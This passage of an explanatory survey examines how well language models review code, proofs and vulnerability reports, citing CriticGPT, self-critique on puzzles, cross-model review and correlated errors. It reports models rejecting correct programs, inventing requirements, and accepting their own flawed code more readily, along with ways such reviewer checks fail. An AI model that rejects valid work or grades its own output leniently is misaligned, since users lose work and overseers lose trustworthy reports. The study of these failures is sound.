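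Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers, who came from the same pool of contractors, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know particular software libraries. The paper acknowledges that better reviewers surely exist.

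Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. However, a person had already caught each of those bugs, so this result cannot show whether CriticGPT finds such bugs when people miss them.

CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. One task asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. In outline, ChatGPT wrote:

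```
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

CriticGPT flagged a real security hole. The check would accept a file in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir-private/passwords`, because the path also starts with `/safedir`. But CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the task doesn't require writing.

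Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

### Where a classifier failed and where the critics failed

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This reverses the gap on summaries, because here the critics could describe flaws that a model trained only to give verdicts had missed.

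The two tasks differ in difficulty, though. A critic gets credit if any of its comments describes the bug, regardless of its other comments, whereas a classifier must give a single verdict. Still, the result shows that a confident "no bug" from one method is weak evidence of what another method would find, even when both use similar models.

A less prominent experiment comes closest to having a model review what it cannot produce. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt hard programming-contest problems many times, until they had one solution to each that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running either. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect the comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT had needed a great many attempts to find the correct solutions, while the critic had only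 one attempt at each critique. Still, the critic did well on ordinary code but gave no clear help on problems that a similar model could rarely solve.

### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen paired a correct program with a faulty one for each of more than 700 short tasks from three collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models judged the roughly 1,400 programs, giving a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or both plus a fix. The table gives both error rates, in percent, for the two larger collections.

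| Model | Prompt | HumanEval: correct rejected | HumanEval: faulty accepted | MBPP: correct rejected | MBPP: faulty accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 26.2 | 2.4 | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| | + explanation | 58.5 | 0 | 74.1 | 0 |
| | + fix | 73.2 | 0 | 87.9 | near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 26.2 | 2.4 | 58.5 | 6.6 |
| | + explanation | 34.1 | 1.2 | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| | + fix | 36.0 | 0.6 | 62.3 | 5.4 |
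| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict | 25.6 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 10.3 |
| | + explanation | 23.2 | 7.3 | 35.1 | 11.1 |
| | + fix | 34.1 | 5.5 | 39.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict | 57.3 | 17.1 | 74.7 | 3.6 |
| | + explanation | 86.6 | 6.7 | 91.9 | 0.4 |
| | + fix | 84.1 | 6.1 | 88.2 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Verdict | 35.9 | 6.7 | 60.9 | 5.3 |
| | + explanation | 31.1 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 7.1 |
| | + fix | 48.8 | 4.9 | 74.3 | 4.3 |

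Every model wrongly rejected far more programs than it wrongly accepted. Claude Opus 4.8 and several other models did the opposite on university proofs. Results were more mixed on QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks. Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs there when asked only for a verdict.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can correctly write most of the short functions in HumanEval and MBPP, yet they review such functions badly, much as the generative AI paradox of West, Lu and colleagues would predict. Jin and Chen did not have the models write the functions before reviewing them, so the comparison relies on averages. But few of the rejected functions can have been too hard for the stronger models to write.

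A reviewer this strict is of little use when most of the code is correct. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are correct. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o would reject about 79 of those 90 and all ten faulty ones, so only about one in nine rejected programs would be faulty. With the shortest prompt, almost one in four would be faulty.

### Why requests for a fix raised false alarms

In the longest prompt, the model must give its yes-or-no verdict first, then an explanation and a fix only "if your answer was NO". Unless the model reasons before it answers, the explanation comes too late to improve the verdict. Requesting an explanation and a fix may instead act as a hint that the code needs fixing.

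The error rates fit this account for two of the models. On MBPP, d′, which measures how well a model tells correct programs from faulty ones regardless of how strict it is, was about 1.3 for Claude and about 1.7 for Gemini under both the shortest and the longest prompt. The longer prompt therefore made these two models stricter but no better or worse at telling the programs apart. The two open models also became stricter, but slightly worse at telling them apart.

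Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of cases, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain, as CriticGPT did with the file opened only for reading. It claimed to find errors at boundaries in 13% and misread the requirements in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

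The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. When this happened, GPT-4o mostly rejected a program and then described it as correct, while Gemini usually accepted a program and then listed faults in it.

When models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output, but matched the recorded type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. These match rates probably understate how well the models diagnosed bugs. In one example, a function that should count a number's digits stops when the number becomes 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and stated the correct one, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it called the bug "missing logic" and the benchmark labeled it "value misuse".

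### Running the reviewer's own fix

A proposed fix makes a vague complaint testable. If a reviewer rejects `largest` and proposes starting from `xs[0]`, anyone can run both versions and see that they differ on [-4, -2]. If the fix had been unnecessary, the two would have agreed on every valid input.

Jin and Chen built a filter on this principle. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

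| Original program | Proposed fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, because the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix introduced an error |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Fall back on the benchmark's tests and have the model judge again, up to twice; keep the rejection if that settles nothing |

On average, the share of correct programs that the five models rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose in most cases, by at most 2.5 percentage points.

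These gains depend on having good tests. The benchmark's tests already show which programs are correct, so running the original program on them would have made the reviewer unnecessary. A team without such tests would get less from the filter, because GPT-4o may misread the requirement when it writes its own tests. Even then, when the two versions disagree on an input, a person can decide which output, if either, meets the requirement.

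### Frontier models on real code changes

The models that Jin and Chen tested are old, and short functions are unlike most professional code. CRBugBench, a benchmark from October 2026, uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to an existing code base. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built it from 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects and 800 changes to one company's private code. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewing models could explore the whole project and run code, and nobody told them there was a bug to find.

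On the open-source changes, Claude Opus 5 described the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in (79.6%) than on those they had missed (64.2%). The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code.

The drop occurred partly because fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, so a reviewer more often had to know how other parts of the software behaved. But this explained only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, with the bugs already fixed, during training.

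Across six leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of cases and commented on it in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading, and only 8% of their actions involved running code. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because it relied on a code comment and the author's description of what the condition was supposed to do, instead of working out what it did.

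Results on other benchmarks are less favourable, though the models tested were older or smaller. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), 62% of GPT-5.2's review comments counted as correct, and it found 56% of the issues. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compared models' reviews of 350 pull requests with human engineers' comments. All eight models did worse as the researchers supplied more of the surrounding code. This seems to conflict with CRBugBench, where many misses occurred because models lacked information about the surrounding code. The results may differ because models in CRBugBench chose what to read, whereas those in SWE-PRBench received a fixed bundle of text, much of it probably irrelevant.

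### Real bugs that count as false alarms

CRBugBench measures how many known bugs a reviewer catches, not how often it raises false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, but each change had only one known bug, so most of the comments could not have matched it. Some of those comments were presumably wrong, but others may have described real bugs that nobody had recorded.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten models search for bugs in 20 open-source projects, frozen as they stood at the start of 2025. They compared the models' reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Asked to audit a whole project at once, models found under 1% of these bugs. When the researchers divided each project into small groups of files, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8%. At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug that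 the maintainers had fixed.

By that measure, more than nine reports in ten were false alarms. But a panel of other models, told to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the reports that both could settle, though one or both left more than a quarter of the reports they examined unsettled. The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the reports from three of the reviewing models and 89% to 95% from the others.

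A low score against a list of known bugs is therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer's reports are false. A reviewer whose reports are nearly all true can still miss most of what matters to the people who maintain the code. Wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up 19% of the models' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a kind of input the program is meant to support, made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. Reviewers of proofs also find a wrong step more easily than a missing case.

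### Security flaws: finding outruns fixing

Demonstrations are especially useful in security, where a successful break-in proves that a flaw exists. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in the academic benchmark CyberGym in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In six months of scanning important software, Anthropic's models flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

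Anthropic publishes a ledger of these findings, many of which come from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in critical software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the November 2 version, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

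Comparing the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings understates the share of real flaws that were fixed, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has seen. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found the criticism only partly justified. The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find by using the model on their own products and then fix quietly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Of these, 629, or about one in eight, were confirmed as patched, so a large backlog remains.

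VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings it assessed were true, partly because the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. The duplicates are weak evidence against the claim, since a flaw that someone else has already reported is still real. The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more troubling. Its maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting the other 19. One project is a small sample, and a maintainer may reject a report because the bug is real but harmless. But in that case, demonstrating the bug would not have been enough to confirm a vulnerability, because someone also has to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

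A fix is harder to confirm than a flaw because the fix has to stop every variant of the attack without breaking the rest of the program. Before accepting it, a maintainer or another model has to review the new code.

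## Reviewing one's own work and reviewing another model's

The easiest model to ask for a review is often the one that wrote the work. If the work is wrong, that model is reviewing something it has just failed to produce correctly. In 2023 several research groups reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them and trying again, but a study of GPT-4 on puzzles found that this often made the answers worse.

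### GPT-4 as its own critic

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four types. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player assigns one of a few colours to every point in a network so that no linked points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for restacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the actions and objects renamed.

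GPT-4 proposed an answer and then checked it under a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a program that is always right did the checking instead. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, verdict only | Exact checker, names first error | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker |
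|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, though on two of them the drop was only a few problems. Colouring was the worst case. This is one of the networks, with a colouring that GPT-4 proposed:

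```
links:     0-7  0-8  0-9  0-11  1-13  2-9  3-8  3-11  3-12
           4-12  5-11  6-9  7-10  7-13  9-11  10-13  11-13
colour 1:  points 0, 1, 2, 4, 13
colour 2:  points 3, 5, 6, 7
colour 3:  points 8, 9, 10, 11, 12
```

The colouring is wrong, because points 1 and 13 are linked and both have colour 1, and points 9 and 11 are linked and both have colour 3. The other 15 links are fine. Repairing it takes some thought, since at least three points have to change colour, but a program can find the clashes with one short loop:

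```
def valid(links, colour):
    for a, b in links:
        if colour[a] == colour[b]:
            return False
    return True
```

In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted 4% of correct colourings and 7% of incorrect ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. In 72 of 100 correct colourings, it objected to a link that did not exist. When GPT-4 rejected a correct answer in the self-critique loop, the loop discarded that answer, and the next attempt was usually wrong.

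The argument from NP assumes that models reliably do tasks that take little computation, but GPT-4 failed at a very easy one, checking graph colourings. The researchers had supplied 100 of the 118 correct colourings in the test, so this failure does not show that GPT-4 judged its own work especially badly.

The prompt also mattered. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, it became nearly perfect at checking Game of 24 answers, and self-critique then solved 32% of those puzzles instead of 3%. On colouring problems, its acceptance rate rose only to 40%, and self-critique solved none of them.

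Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters little, since fresh attempts with an exact checker did about as well as rounds of feedback. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest results suggest that the pattern partly holds for them. *CORE* (2026) compares having models revise their own answers with taking the most common of eight answers. Revision scored 3 points lower than voting on the Game of 24 and 5 to 7 points higher on Blocksworld, the one puzzle on which GPT-4's self-critique had helped. The comparison does not show whether revision improved on the first answer.

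Language models still struggle with graph colouring. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on it, and the fault named in the title is the same one GPT-4 had as a checker. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists overlooked conflicts and confident but invalid colourings among the typical failures. Both papers concern producing a colouring, but a model that submits an invalid one has also failed to catch the conflict before answering.

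### Gains from reviewing another family's answers

In a broader comparison, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine tasks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. They grouped the reviews by whether a model was judging its own answers, those of another model in its family, or those of a model from a different family, and compared the groups by verifier gain. To test that measure, they took 144 pairs of models and drew up to ten new answers per problem, stopping when the reviewer accepted one. The calculated gains predicted the actual gains well.

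Gains from review were smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed answers from other model families. Better problem-solvers gained no more from self-review than weaker ones did. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35 points, lowered their gain from self-review and raised their gain from reviewing other families.

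Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers the more closely the author model's solutions resembled their own. The DeepSeek models count as a separate family in the study, even though they are Qwen models with further training. This classification may understate the advantage of an unrelated reviewer.

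The design probably exaggerates that advantage in another way. A strong model's own work leaves less room for improvement than the work of most other models it reviews, which are weaker. As with the good and poor piles of proofs earlier, the gain can be larger for the weaker author even if the reviewer treats both alike.

Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact. Lu and colleagues point out that a filled-in Sudoku is quick to check. The product of two matrices can also be checked with less work than redoing it, by multiplying both sides by a random column of numbers and comparing the results. Lu and colleagues, who contrast the two tasks, see no such shortcut for matrices, and the models may not have used it.

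### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Suppose an author and a reviewer both assume that "a list of numbers" means positive numbers. The author writes `largest` with a starting value of 0, which gives the wrong result when every number is negative. The reviewer approves it because they made the same assumption, so the approval is not evidence that the function is correct.

Suppose an author answers 80 of 100 problems correctly. The reviewer solves each problem itself, also gets 80 right, and accepts the author's answer if it matches its own. When both get a problem wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so the reviewer accepts it.

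| Problems both get wrong | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Catch rate | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the number expected by chance | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 20, all of them | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 80% |

The reviewer gets 80 of 100 verdicts right in every row, so a user can't tell from its overall accuracy whether it shares the author's mistakes. In the last row it approves everything, so a user learns nothing from its approval beyond what they already knew about the author.

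Language models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

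Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Strong models make fewer real errors, so faulty keys would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues also graded models against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the official key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong when these differed from their own.

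Looking for contradictions can expose some errors, because a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But it cannot expose a shared error that is internally consistent, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. Using a more capable judge does not necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors in grading written work remained correlated across two kinds of judge, even with each vendor's more capable models.

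### Strong authors make mistakes that are harder to catch

A reviewer may also miss mistakes because the author is good at making wrong work look right. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models attempt about 4,400 problems 64 times each and then judge samples of one another's solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. This let them separate the effects of the problem, the author and the reviewer.

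On harder problems, reviewers rejected a larger share of correct solutions, but their catch rate did not change consistently. Many reviewers worked out their own answer and compared it with the author's, like the reviewer in the numerical example. On hard problems, 39% of the reviews that wrongly rejected a solution contained a mistake in the reviewer's own working.

The strength of the model that wrote a solution mainly affected how often reviewers caught wrong solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Nearly every reviewer showed the same pattern, so a particular difficulty with reviewing related models' work cannot explain it.

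The reviewer's problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, macro recall levelled off at around 65, and stronger reviewers were barely better than weaker ones. The models are mostly small and old, but Zhou and colleagues found that problem difficulty and the strength of the author model had similar effects when reasoning models were the reviewers.

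These results suggest another reason why self-review by strong models is disappointing. The author is also a strong model, and the reviewer would probably miss many of the same mistakes if a different, equally strong model had made them.

### Ten current models judging one another's code

To tell whether a model reviews its own work differently, researchers also need to see how it reviews other models' work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, compared the two in ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They collected 109 pairs of programs written by each model. Both programs in a pair answered the same request, but one passed hidden tests and the other failed. Each model reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written them, and could run the code and write tests.

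The three OpenAI reviewers treated their own code very differently from everyone else's:

| | Reviewer's own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs accepted | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |
| Correct programs rejected | 14% to 34% | 45% to 61% |

The models were about 30 percentage points more likely to accept their own code, whether it was right or wrong, so self-review made them more lenient but no better at telling good programs from bad. They weren't told who wrote the code, so something in the code itself must have made them more likely to accept it, perhaps because it was based on the same interpretation of the request that they would have used. They were strict even with code by the other OpenAI models, whereas Lu and colleagues found that models were lenient towards related models.

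Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own flawed programs and 75% of those written by other models. Two other reviewers showed smaller differences in the same direction, and the remaining four showed no clear difference.

None of the ten reviewers was good at this task, so switching reviewers did not solve the problem. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct programs from flawed ones, but it caught only 23% of the flawed programs while accepting 92% of the correct ones. The flawed programs were hard cases because their authors could test them before submitting them as finished. Models had also written the requests from the hidden tests, so some tests may have required behaviour that the requests did not make clear. Models from three families had checked for this, but no person had.

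### Programs fixed and programs broken

A reviewer that rewrites code can fix a faulty program or damage one that worked. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted both outcomes for 116 programming-contest problems of medium and high difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, and each then reviewed both sets of programs. The reviewer could not run any code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a new version.

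| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Fixed | Broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |

Both models fixed GPT-5.5's failed programs far more often than Claude's. Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failures and GPT-5.5 fixed 64%, but each fixed only three of Claude's ten. This fits the finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, although ten failures are too few to measure the difference precisely.

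Claude's success with GPT-5.5's programs is weak evidence that it can review work it could not produce. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems by itself, so it could have ignored the drafts, written its own programs and done slightly better than it did as a reviewer. GPT-5.5's review of its own work is more interesting because it repaired 21 of the 33 programs it had got wrong. But a model that fails once may succeed on a second try without any review. Some of the 33 failures may also not have been programming mistakes, since at least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program.

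GPT-5.5 did the most damage when it reviewed Claude's programs, breaking 13 of the 106 that worked. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues noticed that the reviewer tended to discard the program's original approach in harmful reviews and repair a single fault in helpful ones, but they did not measure how often each happened. They suggest having the reviewer decide whether a program needs changing before writing anything.

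### A different reviewer or a better one

Lu and colleagues recommend a reviewer from another family, but for Claude's programs that was the worst option tested. What happens after a false alarm explains part of the conflict. Verifier gain depends only on how many of the accepted answers are correct, so wrongly rejecting a correct answer only leads to another attempt. In the code experiment, a false alarm could lead to a working program being replaced with a broken one, just as GPT-4 replaced correct colourings with wrong ones after criticising its own work. A strict outside reviewer can therefore improve verifier gain but reduce the number of working programs.

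The studies' results on self-review also differ, with a gain of 15 programs for GPT-5.5 and none for Claude. Xiang and colleagues point out that Claude spent 86 seconds on a typical problem and GPT-5.5 only 39, so Claude may already have caught most of what a second reading would find. Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the small gains of reasoning models.

It is less clear whether another company's model helps because it is different or because it is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from variety, because on the 29 items with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76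 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. On the ten programs alone, however, Claude's reviews scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's.

Song relied on an automatic matching program that nobody checked by hand, and could not verify some records of Claude's reviews. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared mistakes, because Claude inserted them on purpose and they may not be mistakes it would make by accident and then miss.

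## Ways to make a model's review more reliable

Users and developers can add a second reviewer, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. They can also give the reviewer more information, have it read the work several times, train it on experts' reviews, or require evidence that someone else can check. Some of these measures are unavailable for problems that nobody has solved.

### A reference solution and a marking scheme

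Olympiad graders usually have a reference solution and a marking scheme, which sets out how many of the seven points each part of the argument earns. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same materials help models. They collected 435 machine-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with and without the materials. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of grades within one point of the experts' grade.

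| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6 | 39.9 | 70.0 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 |

Two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. With both materials, OpenAI's o3 came fairly close to that figure. Without them, it graded bad proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high.

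The marking scheme accounted for most of the improvement, but part of it came from matching how the experts awarded points, not from judging the mathematics better. Two graders can agree on what a proof achieves and still disagree on whether it deserves two points or three. A marking scheme settles this, and the experts and the models used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its grades moved further from the experts'.

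The materials seem to help less when the reviewer only has to accept or reject. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model Qwen3-30B on a set of mostly flawed proofs. Of the proofs it accepted, only 23% were correct when it had no marking scheme, and 24% when it had one. On problems with a numerical answer, giving the model the answer instead of a scheme raised the share of accepted solutions with the right answer from 60% to 92%, but this only required comparing two numbers.

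The same team had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 were flawed, but GPT-5 accepted seven. (The paper gives its accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 of 48 is 85.4%.) Neither including a correct solution in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed the problem.

In a newer study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found a modest benefit. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems, producing 48 solutions of varying quality. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count far more than small ones. Two experts agreed at 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 against the experts' grades without the materials, and every model stayed below 0.70 with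 them. The materials raised agreement by an average of 0.06. Some small models, such as GPT-5-mini, did worse with the materials, often because they could not follow the reference solution and made things up.

A single reference solution may also take a different approach from the proof under review. A grader that can solve the problem one way may still be unable to judge how much progress an unfinished attempt has made by another. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gathered many human solutions to each problem from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped them by approach, picked the group closest to the submitted proof, and wrote a marking scheme from it before grading. This brought its grades closer to those of human graders. Without the references, it had come within one point of the human grade on only 32% of one set of competition solutions, whereas giving every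 solution the most common grade would have done so on 56%.

All of this requires that somebody has already solved the problem. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that a new theorem under peer review has no reference solution, and that nobody yet knows how to write a good marking scheme without one. A reference can therefore help a model grade an exam it could not have passed, but it cannot help with unsolved problems, where people would most like to rely on the model's review.

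### Eight readings instead of one

A reviewer that misses a flaw on one reading may find it on the next. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* therefore proposes accepting a proof only if the reviewer accepts it on each of several separate readings. Kong and colleagues used this rule with eight readings in the automatic verifier they built to grade proofs for AdvancedMathBench.

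One reading by this verifier accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and caught 77.0% of flawed ones. If its mistakes were independent from one reading to the next, the chance that a correct proof would pass all eight would be

$$0.814^8 \approx 0.19$$

Fewer than one in 100,000 flawed proofs would pass all eight. The rule would also reject four out of five correct proofs, which would make it useless to authors. The measured rates were very different from these.

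| | One reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Flawed proofs caught | 77.0% | over 99.99% | 85.0% |

The eight readings largely agreed. Nearly every correct proof got the same verdict each time. A single reading missed 23% of the flawed proofs, and all eight missed the same 15%, so about two-thirds of the flawed proofs missed by one reading were also missed by all the others.

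The published rates fit a test set of 34 correct and 60 flawed proofs. With those numbers, seven more readings of each proof caught about five more flawed proofs and rejected about one more correct proof. The test is small, but the extra readings are worthwhile where most submissions are wrong. If 20% of submitted proofs are correct, they raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 47% to 57%, though the model has to read each proof eight times instead of once.

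The consistency is surprising, since Kong and colleagues had chosen these proofs partly because an untrained version of the same model judged them inconsistently. Training apparently made the verdicts more consistent, including many of the wrong ones.

Other reviewers also tend to give the same verdict when they review a proof again. In *TCS-Bench*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro criticise its own proofs of research theorems several times. When it accepted a proof, the verdict was unanimous in 93.4% of cases. When reviewers give grades instead of verdicts, repetition mainly makes the grades more stable. Ma and colleagues took the median of five gradings by o3, and the share of grades within one point of the experts' rose from 75.5% to 77.7%.

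Repeated readings create more work when the goal is a list of errors instead of a verdict, because each reading adds false alarms that someone has to check. In an example from Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, each reading reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, so an author who runs ten readings has to work through about 100 reports to find one critical error. Most of the effort in separate readings may also go to the same pages.

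The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) avoids some of this duplication by dividing the work. One model splits a paper into parts and assigns more computation to the difficult ones. Other models check one part each, with the whole paper available for reference. A final model merges their reports, removes duplicates, and searches the web to check that the papers and theorems the reports cite exist.

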